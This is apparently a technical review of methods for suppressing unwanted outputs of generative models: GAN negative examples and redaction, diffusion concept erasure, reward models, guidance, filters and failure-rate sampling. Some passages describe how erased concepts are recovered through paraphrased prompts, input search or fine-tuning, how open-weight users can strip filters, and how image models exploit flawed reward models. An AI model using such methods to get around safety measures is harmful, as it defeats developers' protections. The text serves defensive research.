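| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. After any of these corrections, it was less toxic. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did less damage to ordinary prediction. On a second set of prompts, however, the clean model did better in this comparison. With steering, the benefit of 4chan text was greatest when it made up about 10 per cent of the training data, and declined beyond that.

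Li and colleagues' explanation for this is that when a concept is rare in the training data, the model's internal representation of it may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing one also affects the others. In a small artificial experiment, adding examples of a rare pattern reduced this overlap. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of language models whose training data included 4chan text.

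A model that has seen insults can learn to avoid them, but the same approach may not suit dangerous knowledge. A model that has learned how to make a weapon still has that knowledge in its weights if someone later removes its tendency to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so the filtered models did not need the removed material to recognize the subject.

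## Ways to forbid outputs the data never contained

A clean training set does not show which outputs are unacceptable, so developers who want to forbid some must get that information elsewhere. It can come from deliberately damaged images, a rule-checking program, a classifier or people's judgements. They can apply it during training, to a trained model, while the model generates, or to finished outputs.

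### Negative examples during training

An ordinary GAN discriminator learns to reject whatever its generator currently produces. In *Negative Data Augmentation*, Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021) also trained the discriminator to reject real images they had deliberately damaged. Their jigsaw method cuts a photograph into quarters and shuffles them. Each quarter still looks like part of a photograph, so the discriminator has to learn how the parts fit together. Random static would also be a correct negative example, but it would teach the discriminator little because it is so unlike a photograph.

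If $p_G$ is the distribution of the generator's outputs and $\bar p$ that of the damaged images, the training objective becomes

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[\log(1-D(x))]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\bar p}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

In most of the experiments $\lambda$ was 0.25, so damaged images had three times the weight of generated ones. Sinha and colleagues prove that the best generator still reproduces the data distribution exactly, provided no damaged image lies in that distribution's support. The proof assumes unlimited data and networks that can represent any distribution. In practice, many generators fit a limited training set about equally well, and the negative examples help rule out some of the bad ones.

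The proviso about the support matters a great deal. The table shows FID, where lower is better, for a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Without any altered images, the FID was 18.64.

| Alteration | Altered images treated as real | Altered images treated as fake |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled quarters | 98.09 | 12.61 |
| A patch replaced by its average colour | 79.72 | 14.69 |
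| Mirror image | 16.65 | 124.32 |

A mirrored photograph is usually still realistic, so labeling it fake penalized the generator for valid outputs. Even suitable negatives sometimes helped little. On a collection of celebrity faces, using images with shuffled quarters as negatives improved FID only from 38.14 to 37.24.

Negative examples can also correct a specific error. A GAN trained on pictures of six dots generated pictures with anywhere from two to eight. When Sinha and colleagues added pictures of four, five and seven dots as negatives, the model generated only pictures with six. They had to know that the number of dots mattered and be able to draw the wrong number. Both were easy for dots, but correcting hands this way would require someone to make convincing pictures of malformed ones.

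### Redacting a finished GAN

Training a large model again is expensive, so Kong and Chaudhuri start from a GAN that has already been trained and continue training it with a new source of fakes. If $p_\Omega$ is a distribution over the undesirable set $\Omega$, the fake examples come from

$$p_{\text{fake}}=\lambda\,p_G+(1-\lambda)\,p_\Omega$$

They remove any real examples that belong to $\Omega$, so the method also works when the undesirable set overlaps with the data. The discriminator aims for softened targets, such as $\alpha_+=0.9$ for real examples and $\alpha_-=0.1$ for fake ones. Let $p_{\bar\Omega}$ be the data distribution with everything in $\Omega$ removed and the rest scaled up to compensate. Kong and Chaudhuri prove that the optimal solution is

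$$p_{G^*}=p_{\bar\Omega},\qquad D^*=\frac{\alpha_+\,p_{\bar\Omega}+\alpha_-\,p_{\text{fake}}}{p_{\bar\Omega}+p_{\text{fake}}}$$

With $\lambda=0.8$, the discriminator gives every undesirable output a score of 0.1 and every acceptable one about 0.54. Training the generator to raise the scores of its outputs therefore pushes it away from $\Omega$.

Their three algorithms differ in how the developer describes the undesirable set:

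- Samples: The developer supplies a collection of undesirable examples, and the algorithm uses them as additional fakes.
- A validity check: In each round, the model generates $T$ outputs, a program checks them, and the invalid ones join the fakes for further training. This is a simplified version of the method that Hanneke and colleagues analysed.
- A classifier: A network $f$ estimates the probability that an output is acceptable. Where $f(x)$ falls below a threshold, the algorithm replaces the discriminator's score $D(x)$ with $\alpha_-+(D(x)-\alpha_-)f(x)$. If $D(x)=0.6$ and $f(x)=0.2$, for example, the score drops to 0.2. The gradient of $f$ also shows the generator how to change the output.

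In the main test, Kong and Chaudhuri removed one class of image from models that had trained for 200 passes through the data. The table gives the percentage of outputs in the forbidden class:

| Dataset | Forbidden class | Before | Samples | Validity check | Classifier | Further passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Zeros | 11 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Aeroplanes | 13 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.16 | 30 |
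| STL-10 | Aeroplanes | 6.2 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 40 |

Redaction took 4 to 20 per cent as many passes as the original training. The validity check on CIFAR-10 also needed 30,000 verdicts on generated images, which would be cheap to get from a program but expensive to get from people.

These results may somewhat overstate the methods' success, because the classifier that defined the forbidden class also measured success. A generator can score well by producing aeroplanes that the classifier fails to recognize. Kong and Chaudhuri suggest that a variant of the third algorithm could be used to produce such images deliberately.

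The classes in this test were all present in the training data, but two further experiments concern flaws that were absent from it. Some digits from the MNIST model had many white pixels along the border, and Kong and Chaudhuri set the threshold for this flaw so that no training image exceeded it. With a border two pixels wide, about 55 of 50,000 outputs had the flaw before redaction, and between 2 and 16 had it after only four further passes, depending on the settings.

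The other flaw was ambiguity, such as a picture that looks partly like one kind of object and partly like another. No CIFAR-10 training image counted as ambiguous, so deleting ambiguous images from the data would have left the model unchanged. Redaction reduced ambiguous outputs from 2.28 to 1.67 per cent, or from 17.2 to 14.9 per cent under a looser definition of ambiguity. FID improved from 36.2 to about 27.

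This reduction is much smaller than the one for aeroplanes. One likely reason is that the theorem assumes a generator that can represent the ideal distribution. A real GAN has to cross the gaps between classes, where many ambiguous pictures lie, and redaction cannot stop it from doing so.

Kong and Chaudhuri also conclude that examples the original discriminator scored as less realistic are harder to redact. If so, flaws unlike anything in the data would be harder to redact. But Kong and Chaudhuri measure ease of redaction by how far the discriminator's score falls. If all undesirable examples end with similarly low scores, those that started higher must fall further, so a smaller fall may not mean that an example is harder to redact.

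### Erasing concepts from diffusion models

Most current image models respond to a prompt, which offers another way to describe what is forbidden. *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models* (2023) changes the part of the network that interprets the prompt, so that a forbidden prompt $c$ has the same effect as a permitted one, $\hat c$:

$$p_{G'}(x\mid c)=p_G(x\mid\hat c)$$

Many methods of concept erasure for diffusion models alter the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, so that the name of a forbidden subject produces an image of something else. Other prompts should work as before. One reason to edit models, according to *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), is that they may generate problematic images even if the training set contained none.

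Erasure can be very cheap. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports removing 100 celebrities from a model in 4.3 seconds on a single graphics processor. But a method that redirects a name may leave the model able to draw the subject when a prompt describes it in other words. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested this with 206 concepts and five erasure methods. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier did not find the erased concept, for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and for three of the methods:

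| Model | Objects, prompted by name | Objects, long description | Unsafe content, prompted by name | Unsafe content, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.7 | 23.2 | 47.1 | 60.6 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 61.7 | 80.5 | 70.7 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 73.8 | 62.4 | 66.7 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 65.5 |

MACE almost always suppressed an object that the prompt named, but when the prompt described the object without naming it, the object still appeared three times in ten. When prompts described unsafe content, none of the methods did much better than the original model. One would expect this if the model composes many unsafe pictures from ordinary elements, since redirecting a few words leaves those elements in place.

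*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) raises the related problem of defining what should be erased. Someone who erases "vehicle" presumably wants to erase "car" and "red car" too, but standard tests do not check this. Erasure also often damages concepts it should leave intact. After MACE erased an object, the model still drew 91.6 per cent of randomly chosen other objects correctly, but only 79.4 per cent of similar ones. For example, a model with "bicycle" erased had trouble drawing motorbikes. Wei and colleagues also found that the edited models took two to ten times as long to generate an image. UCE only changes existing weights, so its slowness probably comes from the software used in the test rather than the method.

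Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish methods that steer a model away from a concept from those that make the model unable to draw it. They tried to recover erased concepts in several ways, such as searching for unusual inputs or supplying part of a picture. Methods that resisted the input search did more damage to the model's pictures of unrelated subjects. A classifier recognized those subjects in 52 to 60 per cent of pictures from models treated with the three most resistant methods, compared with 70 to 75 per cent for the other methods. Some of the resistant methods still failed when the model received part of a picture.

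An erased concept can also return without anyone trying to recover it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. After erasure with ESD, the model drew the erased people in 14 per cent of tests before fine-tuning and 95 per cent after. With MACE the rate rose from 4 to 39 per cent, and with UCE it stayed below 1 per cent. UCE was also stable on unsafe content, but it had removed little of it, since 65 per cent of the test images were unsafe before fine-tuning and 67 per cent after.

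In a simplified linear model, Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that some of the concept must return whenever fine-tuning changes the weights in a direction that overlaps with the erased one. The amount can be small, as the UCE results show. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also finds that the outcome depends on the method and the concept, and that an object returns more easily than an artistic style.

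In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined edited models that no longer produced a concept when prompted. Adjusting the models' internal activity often brought back objects and nudity, but most of the artistic styles and copyrighted characters seldom returned. The adjustments came from the original model, so they may have supplied part of what returned. Shi and colleagues therefore claim only that a model can suppress a concept in its outputs and still respond to signals for it.

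### Training on judgements of flaws

Instead of naming a forbidden subject, people can judge what the model actually produces. A common method asks them which of two outputs is better and trains a reward model $r$ to predict their answers. Developers then train the generator to earn a high reward without moving too far from its original distribution $q_0$. If $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away, the ideal result is

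$$q(x)\propto q_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose 10 per cent of a model's pictures have a malformed hand, such a hand lowers the reward by 2, and $\beta=1$. Training divides the odds of a malformed hand by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the rate falls to 1.5 per cent. A penalty of 5 would reduce it to 0.07 per cent, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero. If the reward model does not detect malformed hands, the rate stays at 10 per cent.

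*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined widely used reward models that score beauty, human preference or agreement with the prompt. None of them penalized structural flaws adequately, so the flaws persisted through training. The paper proposes adding a reward model that specifically detects these flaws. Training can also target a flaw by using pairs of pictures that differ only in that flaw, like the intact and damaged bodies in the FLUX.1-dev experiment.

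Preferences between whole images don't show which part was wrong. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), annotators therefore marked the places where an image looked implausible or departed from its prompt. Each mark covers a disc whose radius is one-twentieth of the image's height, so a few marks are enough for most defects. The annotators also scored each image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, agreement with the prompt, beauty and overall quality. A model trained on these marks and scores can learn, for example, that the hand in a portrait was wrong but the rest was fine.

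Rare flaws are harder to learn from any such collection. *MagicMirror* (2025) labels artifacts in generated images, and abnormal anatomy is the most frequent kind. A detector trained on these labels without adjustment would concentrate on anatomy and miss many rarer flaws. It might also learn to label every picture with hands as defective. To counter this, *MagicMirror* changes how often each kind of flaw appears in training and rewards more than the final verdict.

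*ArtifactLens* uses only hundreds of labelled examples to adapt general models that can read images and text to detect flaws. When a language model wrote the instructions for these detectors, it tended to include a rule to report a flaw only when confident. Such a rule reduces false alarms but causes more missed flaws, which is the wrong trade-off for a developer who wants to prevent rare but serious outputs.

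### Staying close to typical outputs

A developer can also change how the model samples without changing its weights. In a GAN, truncation keeps the random inputs close to their average, where most of the generator's training inputs fell. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, multiplying them by 0.7 reduces the share below −2 or above 2 from 4.6 to 0.4 per cent. Pictures from those outer inputs become rare, whether malformed or merely unusual.

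Truncation helps when bad outputs come from extreme inputs, but they don't always. In the earlier example of a GAN that has to cross from −2 to 2, the inputs that lead into the gap lie in the middle of the range. With a slope of 20, they produce 10 per cent of the outputs, and restricting the inputs to the middle half of the range would double this to 20 per cent. Discarding the inputs where the generator is steepest works better for errors between clusters.

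Nucleus sampling is a similar method for language models that excludes the least likely tokens. It helps avoid improbable words, but a false birthday may not be improbable. If a model assigns equal probability to all 365 dates, keeping 95 per cent of the probability still leaves 347 dates to choose from.

In diffusion models, classifier-free guidance favours pictures that are especially typical of the prompt. In 2024, Karras and colleagues proposed replacing its estimate without the prompt with one from a weaker version of the same model, such as a smaller one with less training:

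$$\hat x=\hat x_{\text{weak}}+w\,(\hat x_{\text{strong}}-\hat x_{\text{weak}})$$

The idea is that both models make the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one makes them more often. At a single noise level, the formula corresponds to sampling from a density proportional to

$$p_{\text{strong}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(x)}{p_{\text{weak}}(x)}\right)^{w-1}$$

Suppose an output in the gap between two clusters has 1 per cent of the density of a typical output under the strong model, and 10 per cent under the weak model. With $w=2$, its relative density falls to 0.1 per cent. An unusual but valid output with a relative density of 10 per cent under both models stays at 10 per cent. Squaring the strong model's density alone would have reduced the valid output to 1 per cent, so the weak model helps to separate errors from rare but valid outputs.

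The separation is imperfect. If the weak model gives the rare valid output 20 per cent because it spreads its probability too widely, guidance halves that output's relative density. If both models give the gap 10 per cent, guidance does not suppress it. A high $w$ therefore tends to reduce variety, while mistakes that both models share remain. Dynamic Guidance, which uses a classifier instead, also increased precision on ImageNet but reduced recall.

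Guidance also requires extra computation because the program runs a second network at each step. A small weak model adds less computation than a full-sized one.

### Checking finished outputs

The simplest way to forbid an output is to inspect it before anyone sees it. A classifier can do this without changing the generator, and it can judge the finished picture regardless of what caused the flaw. But any filter can miss bad outputs, as the trajectory-variance filter missed malformed hands.

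If 5 per cent of a model's outputs are bad, a filter that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones lowers the share of bad outputs to about 0.55 per cent. It discards 9.25 per cent of all outputs, and slightly more than half of those are good. If only one output in 1,000 is bad, the same filter discards about 55 good outputs for every bad one it catches. A filter for a rare flaw therefore needs a very low rate of false alarms, but reducing false alarms usually makes the filter miss more bad outputs.

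Adding a filter to a redacted model provides less protection if both rely on the same classifier. In the example, perfect redaction would remove every bad output the classifier can recognize, so using it again as a filter would catch none of those that remain. A second classifier with different weaknesses, or a human reviewer, would add more protection.

Kong and Chaudhuri point out that a filter uses memory and time after deployment, and that a developer who hands the model to someone else cannot make them use the filter. Anyone who downloads open weights can leave the filter out or replace a text encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings. Redaction is harder to remove because it changes the weights, though the experiments with erased celebrities show that even well-meant fine-tuning can undo such a change.

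### How many samples it takes to find a rare failure

All of these methods need someone to describe the unwanted output, recognize it or obtain samples of it. The dots example required a person who knew that six was the right number, and the white borders example required a program that could measure the borders. Guidance needs less information about the unwanted output, but it only suppresses errors that the weaker model or classifier exposes. These methods can all miss a rare flaw that nobody has foreseen, so developers also generate many outputs and look for anything wrong.

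If a model produces bad outputs at a rate $p$, the chance that $n$ independent outputs are all good is $(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.001$ and $n=3{,}000$, this is just under 5 per cent. A tester who finds no bad output among 3,000 can thus say with about 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. More generally, to be wrong with a probability of at most $\delta$, the tester needs about

$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

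samples, which agrees with the order of magnitude that Hanneke and colleagues give for checking a finished model. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the rate is roughly $3/n$. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million outputs takes about three million samples without a single failure.

A limit of 0.1 per cent may be reassuring for extra fingers but not for a more serious fault. A service that generates ten million images a day could produce up to 10,000 bad ones and still be consistent with the clean test. In Kong and Chaudhuri's experiments, one setting reduced the rate of forbidden digits to a figure that rounded to zero. Even if none had appeared among 50,000 outputs, the true rate could have been as high as 0.006 per cent.

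The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every bad output. If the judge misses half of them, finding none in 3,000 samples only shows that the rate is below 0.2 per cent. If the judge is a classifier that cannot recognize the flaw at all, the test sets no limit on the rate, however many samples are checked.

The test prompts must also resemble those of real users. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains a phrase that always leads to a bad output. A test with 3,000 ordinary requests would miss the phrase about 74 per cent of the time. A tester who suspected the phrase could find the problem with a single request, which is why developers also write adversarial prompts. But chosen prompts do not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use, and they cover only the phrases that somebody thought to try.
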